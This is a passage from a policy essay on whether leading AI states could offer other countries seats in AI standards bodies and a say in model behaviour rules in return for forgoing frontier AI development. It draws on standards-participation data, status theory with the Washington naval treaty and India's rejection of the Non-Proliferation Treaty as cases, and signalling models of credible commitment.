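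A small company may want something other than royalties. In *Private Benefit from Public Good?*, Waguespack and Fleming (2005) studied American start-ups that took part in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core standards, and measured success by whether a start-up went public or was bought. Their later *Scanning the Commons?* (2009) proposes four ways taking part could help, including winning endorsement for the start-up's own technology. Selection is a problem here too, since start-ups with good engineers are probably more likely both to attend and to attract buyers. If the buyer is foreign, the start-up's home country may keep little of the gain.

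In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli argue that how much a country's firms gain from international standards depends heavily on how standard-setting is organised at home. European countries typically have one national standards body that tells firms about proposals early and presents a common position abroad. The United States has hundreds of competing standards bodies, so its firms often have less influence in ISO than the size of the American economy would suggest. If this is right, a recipient might gain more from reorganising its own standards system than from an additional vote.

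### Who can use a seat

Formal access to ISO is widely available. All 130 full members can join committees and take part in running the organisation, so a leading state that offered one of them a seat would be offering something that member already had.

Many members make little use of their seats. In 2025 the World Bank and ISO surveyed 116 national standards bodies about their work in ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* gives the results for 2024, shown here with medians in brackets.

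| Income group | Committees joined, average | Delegates sent to ISO committee plenaries, average | Delegates from private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 (3) | 9 (1) | 20% |
| Lower-middle | 41 (5) | 14 (3) | 16% |
| Upper-middle | 125 (48) | 65 (5) | 23% |
| High | 228 (70) | 525 (58) | 57% |

The medians are far below the averages, so a few active countries account for much of the participation in every group. The typical low-income country sent one delegate in the whole year. Most delegates from richer countries work for companies that will use the standard, while nearly half of those from low-income countries work for their national standards body.

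The gap is widest in technical fields. Low-income countries make up 13% of the countries on ISO's food and agriculture committees but only 1.4% on its information technology committees, where high-income countries make up 86%. Writing AI standards takes much the same expertise as writing other information technology standards, so most low-income recipients would probably struggle to use a seat on an AI committee.

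Anyone can join the IETF, but participation is still uneven. In 2024, 80% of its 7,831 participants came from Europe and North America. *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* (Cath, 2026) argues from fieldwork there that cultural practices undermine the organisation's commitment to openness.

The World Bank found that countries were more likely to adopt standards they had helped to develop. Their delegates may have improved the standards, but countries also tend to join committees whose standards they already plan to use.

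South Korea gained influence over standards after building up its industry. In the 1960s it set up testing, certification and export inspection, and used government purchasing to reward firms that met its standards. It became a leading author of international standards later, mainly between 1996 and 2014. Poorer countries can sometimes lead in a narrow field they know well. Ethiopia, for example, writes standards for teff, a local grain.

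A large market can bring influence without a seat. After voluntary agreements on phone chargers stalled, the EU passed a law in 2022 that required USB-C. Companies found separate European models impractical, and Apple gave up its own connector. India could put similar pressure on AI companies, so it has less reason than a small country to accept a vote in place of money.

### What taking part costs

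Serious participation in standards work takes years of skilled effort. Regular IETF participants spend about nine hours a week on IETF work, and the organisation estimates that they need 15 to 20 years to feel they understand its processes well. IBM spent an estimated $500 million on standards in 2005, about 8.5% of its research budget.

Travel is cheap by comparison. If each delegate cost $5,000 to send, the average low-income country would have spent $45,000 on ISO plenaries in 2024 and the average high-income country $2.6 million. A leading state could easily pay the difference. ISO already sponsors delegates from some developing countries. CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026) reports that virtual meetings have reduced travel costs.

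Funding delegates' travel is easier than providing engineers. A delegate needs time to prepare and companies at home that can explain which version of a rule they would prefer. Training and money for local laboratories would make a seat more useful, so a leading state that cut these material benefits to pay for the seat would reduce the seat's value.

### What a say in AI standards could bring

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI writes standards that define terms and describe how an organisation should manage AI and its risks. The standards don't cover who may train a frontier model, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them.

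Some AI standards matter more because they support a law. The World Bank's *Making Standards a Springboard for Development, Rather Than a Straitjacket* explains how this works under the EU's AI Act. Suppliers of high-risk AI, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, will need a risk management system, but the act leaves the details to standards that European bodies write. A company that follows those standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which makes it easier to show that it complies with the law.

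Suppose a Kenyan company sells recruitment software in Europe. It would save money if the European standard for that software accepted tests from a laboratory in Nairobi, and it might lose its European business if the standard required tests that only large firms could afford. Kenya could therefore gain from a say in the details, but it would need that say in the European standards bodies, which Washington and Beijing don't control. A leading AI state can more credibly offer other countries a say in its own testing rules.

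AI standards would probably earn less in royalties than 5G standards, because standards for managing or testing AI contain few inventions that a company could license. Protocols that connect AI models to other software might contain more, but if their owners let everyone use them for free, a country would gain from using them rather than from owning patents.

Forgoing frontier AI would also reduce what a state could earn from a seat, because the state gives up the companies most likely to invent things that frontier developers need. It would keep companies that build applications or that run or test finished models, so a vote on how to certify medical AI could be worth more to it than a vote on the design of training clusters.

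### What a say in model behaviour rules could bring

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents cover whose instructions a model should follow when the company, a business customer and a user disagree, which requests it should refuse, and how it should handle controversial subjects. Developers can revise them without asking any government, and training does not always make the model follow them.

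A recipient could use a say in these rules to make models more useful at home. A model might tell users to see a doctor when the nearest one is a day's journey away, so a health ministry could ask for fuller medical answers in places where nurses treat most patients. The recipient could also ask for advice that fits local culture, since advice about marriage or inheritance that seems neutral in California may be useless or offensive elsewhere.

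Better performance in local languages would be harder to get through influence over model behaviour rules. A rule can require a model to answer in Amharic, but the quality of the answer depends largely on training data and the developer's effort, so money for Amharic data would probably improve it more than a vote on the rules would.

Legal compatibility is more contentious. Germany bans Holocaust denial, while American law generally protects it, and Thailand punishes insults to the monarchy. A government may want models to respect its laws, but it could also use its influence to make them refuse to criticise its leaders. A government's gains from its seat may not benefit its citizens, as with aid to members of the Security Council.

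The commercial value of a vote on these rules could be small. Suppose a country spends $400 million a year on AI services and better rules would make them worth 5% more, or $20 million. If its vote had a one-in-ten chance of securing those rules, the vote would be worth $2 million a year. These numbers are invented, and the value could be much higher in a country that used one model throughout its schools and hospitals. It could also be close to zero if the developer would have made the change anyway to win customers. OpenAI has more reason to do that for India, one of its largest markets, than for Laos.

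A 2023 experiment gives some evidence that outsiders' opinions can change a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model, then trained a research model on the resulting rules. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. But the participants were individuals from one country, and the experiment didn't measure whether the changes were worth any money to them.

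Governments would often want different rules, and a country with one vote among fifty would usually have to accept a compromise. The right to adjust a model's behaviour within its own borders might suit it better. A developer could allow this through local settings, or by letting the country train its own version of a finished model, with limits on dangerous uses. Its health ministry, for example, could then get the answers its nurses need without persuading 49 other governments.

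## Seats as a source of status for rising powers

A seat can be worth having even if it brings in no aid or royalties, as Australia's campaign for a place on the UN Security Council suggests. A government may want such a seat because other governments would treat it as more important, or because a small club gives it regular contact with powerful states. Its leader can also present the seat to voters as proof that the country has risen.

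### Rank and influence

Status is a position in a hierarchy, and others have to grant it. In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee* (2023), the political scientist explains that states seek status in the eyes of "significant others", the audiences they consider relevant. A government needs others' recognition to become a great power, but not to buy a supercomputer.

A state can have influence, meaning the ability to change a decision, without having status. An official who drafts an AI body's testing rules may shape what companies do in fifty countries while few people know which country she is from. A president who stands beside the American and Chinese leaders at the signing of an agreement gains status, even if American and Chinese aides settled the text weeks earlier. A seat with almost no voting power may therefore satisfy a government that wants status but not one that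 wants influence.

A state can seek status by building up its power and making others acknowledge it, or by holding back and winning respect as a responsible member of the leading group. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, calls these strategies assertion and restraint. A leading state that offers seats in return for forgoing frontier AI needs the recipient to prefer restraint. But frontier AI is also a source of status, so a seat has to make up for the status lost by forgoing it before it can replace any financial compensation.

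### When rising powers cooperate

In *Ascending Order*, Mukherjee (2022) asks why rising powers sometimes support an international order that limits them and sometimes challenge one that is helping them grow. He argues that they want wealth and security, but also want the great powers to recognise them as equals. This equality can be symbolic, so a rising power may accept a smaller fleet or a worse trade deal if the great powers admit it to their club.

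In this account, which Mukherjee calls institutional status theory, a rising power's behaviour depends on an institution's openness and procedural fairness. Openness is how easily a newcomer can become one of the institution's leaders. Procedural fairness is how impartially the institution treats the newcomer compared with the great powers. LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* gives the example of the Security Council, which is closed to new permanent members with a veto. The International Monetary Fund is more open because its votes follow economic size, and the UN General Assembly is fairer because each country has one vote.

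The theory predicts a different strategy for each combination:

| | Rules treat the rising power fairly | Rules favour the great powers |
|---|---|---|
| It can become a leader | Cooperate, even at a material cost | Try to change the rules |
| It cannot become a leader | Try to widen the criteria for leadership | Break the rules or leave |

A state that cares about status may turn down rules it had wanted. In the early 19th century the United States proposed a treaty on warfare at sea, which European states rejected. Britain and France then adopted much of the American position in the Declaration of Paris of 1856, but added a ban on privateering, the use of private ships in war. The United States refused to sign. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* (2022) presents this as a reaction to being denied equal standing. But the United States also had a material reason to refuse, because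 its navy was small and it depended on private ships to become a major naval power.

The same difficulty comes up in Mukherjee's other two historical cases, both about arms control. In each, he follows one country's attitude to one kind of institution over time. This rules out explanations based on lasting differences between countries, but several things usually changed at once.

### Japan and the Washington naval treaty

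At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the total tonnage of large warships each country could have as replacements to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 tons, or 60% as much, for Japan.

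Japanese naval planners had wanted a fleet 70% the size of the American one. They assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50% larger than the defending one. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's at 70%, but 67% larger at 60%. The difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the maximum size the treaty allowed.

Mukherjee's chapter *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022) argues that Japan accepted the lower naval ratio for the sake of status. Japan faced a growing American threat in the western Pacific but wanted to remain one of the conference's "Big Three". Oh's evidence supports this. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who headed the Japanese delegation, admitted that his critics were right from the standpoint of naval defence alone, but thought it more important to improve Japan's international position. His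 delegation also reported home that the Americans were taking care not to hurt Japanese honour.

But Kato wanted more than honour. On 2 December 1921 he told the American and British delegation heads that he needed help justifying 60% to the Japanese public. He said it would help greatly if Japan, the United States, Britain and France signed a proposed agreement to consult on disputes in the Pacific. He also asked the United States to stop building up its bases and fortifications in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave several Japanese islands unfortified in return.

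The treaty gave him most of this. It froze fortifications in Guam and the Philippines, but not Hawaii, and let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that he had said would be very hard to scrap. Fifteen years later, as American officials considered renewing the freeze, one of them searched the conference minutes. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his conclusion that Japan had earnestly wanted the freeze and that the United States had agreed to it largely as a concession.

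Japan gained far more from the freeze than the United States gave up. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the freeze gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, because the American fleet would have no strong bases there at the start of a war. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, expected Congress to refuse money for such bases in peacetime anyway.

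Japan also had financial reasons to accept. Kato said that Japan could borrow only from the United States, and that it was struggling to pay for its own shipbuilding programme and could not match further American construction. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw an advantage in a treaty that would shrink the American fleet too. Without the 60% limit, Japan would probably have faced an arms race that it would lose, so it may have given up little by accepting.

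According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the United States knew from its codebreakers in New York that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were requesting. The final ratio may therefore be as much a result of codebreaking as of Japan's desire for rank.

Status probably made the bargain easier for Kato to accept, but it is impossible to say how much of the 52,500 tons it compensated for. The freeze, the savings and the cuts to the American fleet would have compensated for at least some of that tonnage. Kato valued Japan's standing more than most of his navy did, but he still thought he needed a material concession to defend the deal at home.

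Japan's withdrawal is harder to explain with the theory. Mukherjee gives a large role to the American Immigration Act of 1924, which banned Japanese immigration. In his account, the law convinced many Japanese moderates that the West would never treat Japan as an equal, and it strengthened the treaty's opponents. Oh replies that Japan kept to the treaty for years afterwards. It took part in naval talks in 1927 and signed another agreement in 1930, which gave it a ratio of about 69% in smaller warships. A crowd at Tokyo station cheered the returning negotiators.

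Oh blames the Great Depression, which discredited the politicians who had defended restraint. In 1932 officers assassinated the prime minister, and the navy then forced out many moderates. By 1934 Japan was demanding an equal limit, and on 29 December it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Hull (1934) confirmed this in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*. A newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, quotes the Japanese government calling the inferior ratio "so detrimental to our national prestige".

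Oh's timing is more convincing, though the two accounts are compatible if the hardliners could use the 1924 law as an argument once the economy collapsed. In 1934, the Japanese ambassador in London did blame the law for public anger about the ratio, but President Roosevelt dismissed this as a "smoke screen".

Japanese leaders presented the 60% naval ratio as a sign of great-power rank in 1922, but their successors treated it as a humiliation in 1934. A seat can lose its status value in the same way if a new government decides that equal rank requires equal capabilities.

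### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it tested a bomb before 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, is one of the five states that qualify. India had no bomb at the time, so it could join only by promising never to build one. It refused, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

In *India and the International Order of the Cold War*, Mukherjee (2022) traces India's position from independence in 1947 to the treaty talks of the 1960s. He finds that India supported non-proliferation and universal disarmament as long as it had symbolic equality in the negotiations and the nuclear club remained open to new members. Its attitude changed when the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty that would freeze the number of recognised nuclear powers for 25 years.

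The best evidence that status mattered to India is Mukherjee's finding that it continued to support non-proliferation until the superpowers closed the group of recognized nuclear powers to new members. The obvious rival explanation is fear of China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. But if fear had been the only motive, India might have turned against non-proliferation as soon as China tested.

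However, the timing also fits a security motive. Before there was a treaty to sign, India could support non-proliferation in speeches and keep its own nuclear option. The treaty would have taken that option away while China kept its weapons, so a government worried only about security would also have refused. In 1967 India also sent a senior official, L. K. Jha, to Moscow and Washington to seek guarantees of protection against nuclear attack, but he returned without any that satisfied his government.

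Writers on Indian security tend to give more than one motive for India's rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kumar describes India as committed to disarmament and deeply worried about nuclear weapons in its neighbourhood. He also cites research suggesting that most non-nuclear states joined for what they would gain, including fewer nuclear weapons nearby and help with civilian nuclear energy. IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, mentions both India's security worries and the way the treaty froze its status.

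India may also have objected to the inequality itself. Oates (2023), in a review of *Ascending Order*, argues that rising powers seek justice as well as status and security, and cites the "nuclear apartheid" created by the treaty as an example. If inequality was India's main complaint, joining the privileged states would not have resolved it. Mukherjee thinks India has since moved away from this position. He told 9DASHLINE that India now wants the same privileges as the great powers, which leaves little room for solidarity with other excluded countries.

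India does not seem to have gained much status by defying the treaty. Mukherjee claims that the 1974 test restored India's status, but Ward (2023), in another review of *Ascending Order*, objects that Mukherjee gives no evidence that other states recognised India more afterwards. Ganguly (2023) calls the sanctions that followed crippling and considers India "all but an irrelevant actor" for much of the rest of the Cold War. India may have expected more recognition from the test than it got. It may also have thought a nuclear option against China was worth the sanctions.

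The United States and the Soviet Union never offered India the club membership that might have satisfied it, so the case doesn't show what India would have given up for a seat. But it suggests that a rising power may refuse material benefits if the agreement permanently gives it lower status.

### Other research on status

Larson and Shevchenko's *Quest for Status* (2019) applies social identity theory, which comes from psychology, to China and Russia. According to the theory, people in a low-status group can try to join a higher group, compete with it to raise their own group's standing, or seek recognition for a different quality. Larson and Shevchenko treat these as strategies for states and, like Mukherjee, argue that unjust exclusion from an elite club can turn a rising power against the international order.

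A seat can fail to settle a larger grievance, as it did for Russia. In the late 1990s the G7, a club of rich democracies, let Russia join its summits and became the G8, while NATO was preparing to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic despite Russian objections. The seat gave Russia a visible place among the leading powers but did not end its resentment of NATO. The other G8 members suspended Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea.

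Ward thinks this literature misuses the psychological theory it draws on. In the original theory, someone who moves up leaves a low-status group for a higher-status one, and the relations between the two groups stay the same. A citizen who emigrates fits that description better than a government that joins a council. Ward also criticises Mukherjee for treating states as single rational actors. He finds the account of Japanese moderates losing ground to militarists persuasive, but notes that Mukherjee's theory does not account for such domestic struggles.

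States may still value rank despite these objections, which mainly affect the theory's predictions. A leading state that relied on the theory would consider how open and fair its AI body was, but would overlook which politicians in the recipient country want the seat and how long they will stay in power.

Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) tries to measure status by using the diplomatic missions states send one another as a sign of recognition. It then compares each state's rank with the rank its power would lead it to expect. States with a larger shortfall, which Renshon calls a status deficit, were more likely to start military disputes and wars. Deficits mattered most among a state's peers, so the Indian government may care more about India's rank relative to China than about its rank among all countries.

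Renshon's results are about conflict and don't show that a seat would close a status deficit or make a state accept less money. Embassies are an imperfect measure of status, because governments also open them for trade and to help their own citizens abroad. Still, the results give a leading state a reason to worry about ignoring a country whose power has grown much faster than its recognition.

### Why a seat for everyone marks no rank

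Status is scarce because a state can rank high only if others rank lower. Mukherjee told LSE Review of Books that "the bigger the club, the less prestigious it becomes", and that great powers are therefore reluctant to admit newcomers. Granting a seat, even one without a vote, takes some prestige from the existing members, including the leading state.

Oh's account of Japan shows how much a seat's value can depend on excluding others. Japanese leaders wanted to stand beside the Western powers and above China and Korea, which they considered less civilised. They would have valued a seat much less if every Asian country had received the same one.

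A seat that every state holds can still be valuable because no state is left out, but it can't also give a few states high rank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading state wants restraint from five rising powers and 95 other states. If only the five get seats, each accepts $500 million a year less in material benefits, which saves the leading state $2.5 billion a year. If all 100 get seats, no state gains rank, and each accepts only $5 million a year less in return for being included, which saves $500 million a year.

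The small club saves $2 billion more, but only if the other 95 states don't mind being left out. If each asks for an extra $21 million a year for being excluded, that advantage disappears. Some probably would mind, as did people in the experiments on being heard who knew they had missed out. Governments react similarly when a neighbour might get ahead. Pakistan opposes a permanent Security Council seat for India, and Argentina and Mexico oppose new permanent seats of the kind Brazil wants.

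An organisation can try to give every state some voice and a few states rank by combining a large assembly with a small council, as the UN does. But having only an assembly seat then shows that a state was left off the council. India has belonged to the General Assembly since the UN began and still campaigns for a permanent seat on the Security Council.

### Rank in AI bodies

Mukherjee's theory is about rising powers, so it doesn't apply to most possible recipients. India fits it best. Mukherjee told 9DASHLINE that present-day Japan is no longer rising and mostly accepts a position below the United States, which has helped it gain high status. Canada and Germany may be similar. A poor country with no prospect of joining the great powers might enjoy recognition too, but the naval and nuclear cases provide no evidence of what it would give up in return.

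Some governments openly seek status in AI. The United Arab Emirates has a national strategy to become a world leader in AI by 2031, and India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Brazil has put more emphasis on inclusion. It hosted the 2025 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, where leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN, in which every state has a seat. The Emirati goal is at least as much about capability as about governance, and none of these governments offered to forgo frontier AI in return for recognition.

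An agreement on frontier AI could easily repeat the arrangement that India rejected in 1968. The United States and China would keep their programmes, perhaps under limits, while India promised not to start one, which would again place India in a lower group than China. The Washington treaty was less severe, since it let Japan keep a large fleet and made all three leading naval powers scrap ships. A state that gives up all frontier development while the leading states continue is closer to India's position than to Japan's.

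Restraint also conflicts with openness when an AI body reserves leadership for states that develop frontier AI, because a state that promises not to develop it cannot become a leader. The body could use other criteria, such as market size or work on safety testing, so that India could lead alongside the United States and China without a frontier model. That would give India more of the symbolic equality that Mukherjee describes, if other states took those criteria seriously.

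Disagreement over whether restraint or the seat should come first could also cause trouble. Great powers tend to ask rising powers to act responsibly before admitting them, and rising powers reply that they have no reason to defend an order that isn't theirs. In AI, the United States would want verified restraint before giving India a prominent seat, while India would want the seat first. They could trade restraint for the seat in stages, but India would gain little status from a provisional seat that it could lose if it failed an inspection.

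## Why leading states offer voice and why recipients discount it

A government that gives up frontier AI in exchange for a seat has to trust the leading state to respect that seat for years afterwards. Leading states like to offer voice because they give up little by doing so, but for the same reason a state can promise voice without meaning it.

### What voice costs the giver

A seat on an AI body requires only an office, some staff and a few meetings a year, while a large pool of computing power would cost billions of dollars, which a legislature would probably have to approve. The recipient also can't use a seat to train a frontier model.

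The leading state may not even lose much influence. The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that international organisations run on unwritten rules as well as the written ones that set out who votes. The unwritten rules let powerful states get what they want by other means, such as lobbying the head of the organisation or influencing what comes up for decision.

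His main example is the IMF. The United States had 17% of the votes when he wrote the book, enough to block the few major decisions that need 85%, but he concluded that it "runs the show", according to a book talk summary from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone (2008) looked for American influence in the conditions attached to IMF loans between 1992 and 2002. Loans came with a narrower range of conditions when the borrower received a lot of American aid and badly needed the loan. For ordinary borrowers, the United States mostly left the conditions to the IMF. This evidence is indirect, because Stone inferred American pressure from the pattern of conditions.

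Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes an exchange in which weaker states get more formal control in ordinary times than their power would justify, and in return let the most powerful state take over when its interests are strongly affected. The powerful state can't do this too often, because the others would stop taking part. A seat in such an organisation is therefore worth something, but it is worth least when the most powerful state has the most at stake.

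A leading state can also move a decision to another body. Italy and Canada valued their G7 seats because the United States consulted its closest partners there. When Washington began to work through the larger G20 instead, Italy and Canada kept their seats, but those seats mattered less.

### Why recipients doubt a cheap promise

Credibility (q) is the recipient's estimate, at signing, of the probability that the voice offered is real. If a real vote would be worth 100 to the recipient, the promise of one is worth 100 × q. A leading state can raise q with a costly signal, an act that would not be worth taking unless it meant to keep its promise.

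*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send such signals. They can sink costs by paying for something at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a public promise that voters will hold them to. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Real leaders sometimes bluff, which Fearon acknowledges as a puzzle.

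Tying its hands should suit a leading state that means to respect a recipient's vote, because it never incurs the penalty for breaking its commitment. But an ordinary seat does not tie the state's hands and involves almost no sunk cost. If American officials settle a matter by telephone before the meeting, the recipient still gets to vote, and there may be no visible breach for anyone to punish.

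### An example with sincere and insincere states

Suppose, with invented numbers, that restraint is worth 50 to the leading state and leaves the recipient worse off by 40. A real voice is worth 100 to the recipient, and a sham one is worth nothing. A sincere leading state would let the recipient's votes change decisions it cares about, while an insincere one plans to get around them. The recipient can't tell which it faces, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the leading state is sincere.

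A plain seat reduces a leading state's payoff by 2, whether the state is sincere or insincere. Both kinds would gain 48 if the recipient accepted, so both offer it. The recipient therefore learns nothing new from the offer and values the seat at 20% of 100, or 20. That is less than 40, so the recipient refuses. A sincere state loses a beneficial deal because the recipient can't distinguish it from an insincere one.

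Now suppose the leading state adds a veto for the recipient. This makes a sincere state worse off by 10, because it expects to agree with the recipient most of the time. It makes an insincere state worse off by 60, because the recipient would block actions the state had planned.

| Offer | Sincere state's gain if accepted | Insincere state's gain if accepted | Who offers it | Value to the recipient | Result |
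|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain seat | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 2 = 48 | Both | 20 | Refuses |
| Seat with veto | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 60 = −10 | Only the sincere state | 100 | Accepts |

The veto shows that a leading state is sincere because an insincere state would lose more from it than restraint is worth, while a sincere state would lose less. Spending 30 on a grand headquarters for the AI body would not show this, because both kinds of state would still gain from a deal. A veto so broad that even a sincere state would lose 55 from it would also fail, because neither kind would offer it.

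Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reaches a similar result in a model where joining an institution places the same burden on every state, but reliable states gain more from cooperation. If the burden is light, unreliable states also join and later break their commitments. A moderate burden keeps them out, while a very heavy one keeps out reliable states too. The right level may be hard to find in practice, since a recipient has to guess how much of a burden a veto would be for Washington or Beijing.

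Adding material benefits could also make the plain seat acceptable. With 20 in goods, the offer would be worth 40 to the recipient, which is just enough for it to accept. Even a doubtful seat would therefore replace half of the goods otherwise needed, and the leading state would spend 22 and gain 28. But if the leading state turned out to be insincere, the recipient would have given up 40 and received only 20.

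This mixed offer stops working once the recipient realises that a sincere state would gain 40 instead of 28 by offering the veto. A state that offers the plain seat and some goods is then probably insincere, so the recipient treats the seat as worthless and asks for the full 40 in goods.

Real states are rarely wholly sincere or wholly insincere. In Stone's account, the same leading state respects the rules on routine matters and overrides them when it cares enough. Suppose 30 of the 100 comes from routine decisions, such as the format of test reports, and 70 from a few decisions about releasing powerful models. A state that respects only the routine votes is offering 30, which is less than the 40 that the recipient loses through restraint.

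The example also assumes that real voice is worth far more to the recipient than what it gives up through restraint. If real voice were worth only 30, the recipient would still ask for at least 10 in goods, even with a fully credible veto.

### Features that make a seat harder to fake

A veto is a useful signal of sincerity only if it covers something the leading state cares about. An insincere state would lose something by granting a veto over the release of a frontier model, but not by granting one over a joint declaration. The agreement also has to stop the leading state from avoiding the veto, for instance by secretly deploying the model in its armed forces and claiming that this isn't a release.

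In the example, the leading state could deposit 60 in a fund that recipient states control, and get it back when the agreement ends if it has respected their votes. A sincere state would still gain 43 after losing perhaps 5 in interest and paying 2 for the seat. An insincere state would lose the whole deposit and end up 12 worse off. The money should be in a country where the leading state can't freeze it. But the leading state would need a budget for the deposit, and avoiding that was one of its reasons for offering voice.

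Somebody also has to decide whether the leading state has ignored a vote, and binding arbitration gives that decision to outsiders. Stone argues that courts are harder to influence informally than executives, because judges have to justify their rulings with legal reasons, and he gives the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure as an example. The United States later blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. An agreement on AI would therefore need a way to appoint arbitrators without the leading state's consent.

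A promise that needs ratification takes more political effort at home. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a president has to use time and political favours to win it, and the vote shows that support goes beyond one administration. Martin cites Haftel's research on investment treaties, which developing countries sign in the hope of attracting foreign companies. Foreign investment responded to treaties that both countries had ratified but not to those they had only signed, which suggests that investors saw little value in a signature alone.

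Ratification may still constrain a leader only weakly. Fearon's mechanism depends on people at home punishing a leader who breaks a promise, and American voters might well applaud a president who overrode a foreign veto on an American model. Martin cites evidence that members of military alliances fail to honour their commitments about 25% of the time when war breaks out. Those are formal promises about survival, so a recipient would be unwise to assume that a ratified vote on AI is certain to hold. Even a sincere grant can lose its value after a change of government or a shift in power.

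### Whether strong states bind themselves

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry gives a more hopeful account in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements after major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war is stronger than it will be later. If it took all it could, weaker states would resist, and it would have to keep forcing them to comply. Ikenberry argues that it may do better to let institutions limit its power. In return, weaker states accept an order that favours the winner and may last after its lead has shrunk.

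Weaker states worry that a strong state will either dominate or abandon them. Institutions can ease both worries by giving weaker states regular access to the strong state's decisions and making it harder for the strong state to leave. Ikenberry thinks democracies can more convincingly promise not to dominate or abandon their allies, because allies can follow their debates and lobby their officials. After 1945 the United States helped set up the IMF and the World Bank, and then joined NATO, which kept American troops in Europe and gave European governments a regular say in alliance decisions.

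A leading AI state that expects its rivals to catch up would have a reason to offer real voice now, while others still want what it has. That reason would be much weaker if the state expected AI to extend its lead. A recipient could therefore judge a leading state's sincerity partly by how long that state expects its advantage to last.

One objection, from Stone's work, is that states with good alternatives can't credibly promise to follow rules that would badly hurt them, because everyone knows they could leave. The United States sidelined the UN Security Council when it failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold, a central part of the post-war monetary order, without the agreement of the IMF's other members. Ikenberry could reply that the United States lost some trust through these actions, and Stone also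 thinks the need for legitimacy limits how often a leading state can override an organisation. They disagree more about how well these limits hold when a leading state feels strongly about an issue.

Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on Cold War commitments, doubts that states tie their hands at all. He argues that governments prefer flexible promises because a binding one could drag them into the wrong war. Most decisions by an AI body would have much lower stakes, so a leading state might accept binding votes on testing rules. A veto on using a new model during a military crisis, however, would be much closer to the commitments Reiter studies.

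Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, argue that fear of the Soviet Union held the Western alliance together after 1945. If so, allies may have welcomed American institutions because they needed protection, which is a material benefit. The post-war settlement combined voice with aid and military protection, so it isn't evidence that voice alone would have persuaded anyone.

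### The offer of permanent seats for Africa

In September 2024 the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, announced that the United States would support two permanent Security Council seats for African countries. She later said that Washington opposed giving the new seats a veto because vetoes make the Council "dysfunctional", according to ABC News' *US backs 2 permanent seats for African nations*. At the time, the United States was trying to repair relations with Africa, where many people objected to its support for Israel's war in Gaza, as Reuters' *US supports two permanent UN Security Council seats for Africa* (2024) reports.

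Supporting the seats committed the United States to very little. It would have kept its own veto, and it could not create the seats alone. Two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, including all five permanent members, would have to adopt and ratify the change. A government that didn't want the reform could have announced its support and relied on others to block it. Thomas-Greenfield also said that Washington would draft a resolution, which would have been a somewhat stronger signal. But the Biden administration had only four months left, and the Trump administration had not stated a position when it took office, according to African Business' *Africa divided on Security Council seats, says US ambassador* (2025).

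African leaders objected to the lack of a veto. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, welcomed American support for the seats but said that African members without a veto would be "second-class citizens", according to Dawn's *SA seeks veto rights for Africa in UNSC* (2024). A Wilson Center commentary, *Africa and the US “Non-Proposal” on UN Security Council Reform*, noted that 60% of the Council's agenda concerns Africa and that the African Union's common position, adopted almost 20 years earlier, demands two permanent seats with all the privileges of the current members.

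That position has not softened. In February 2026 President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone, who coordinates the African Union's campaign, repeated the demand for a veto and warned that accepting a diluted reform would weaken Africa's position (Office of the President of Sierra Leone, *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Renewed Unity And Action*, 2026). *A Permanent Seat at the Table of Power* (Magome, 2026) reports that African leaders were still demanding permanent seats at the UN in September 2026. At the same meeting, Botswana's president, Duma Boko, asked that developing countries have a meaningful voice in setting AI standards and safeguards, and noted that they supply many of the minerals and energy resources behind the technology.

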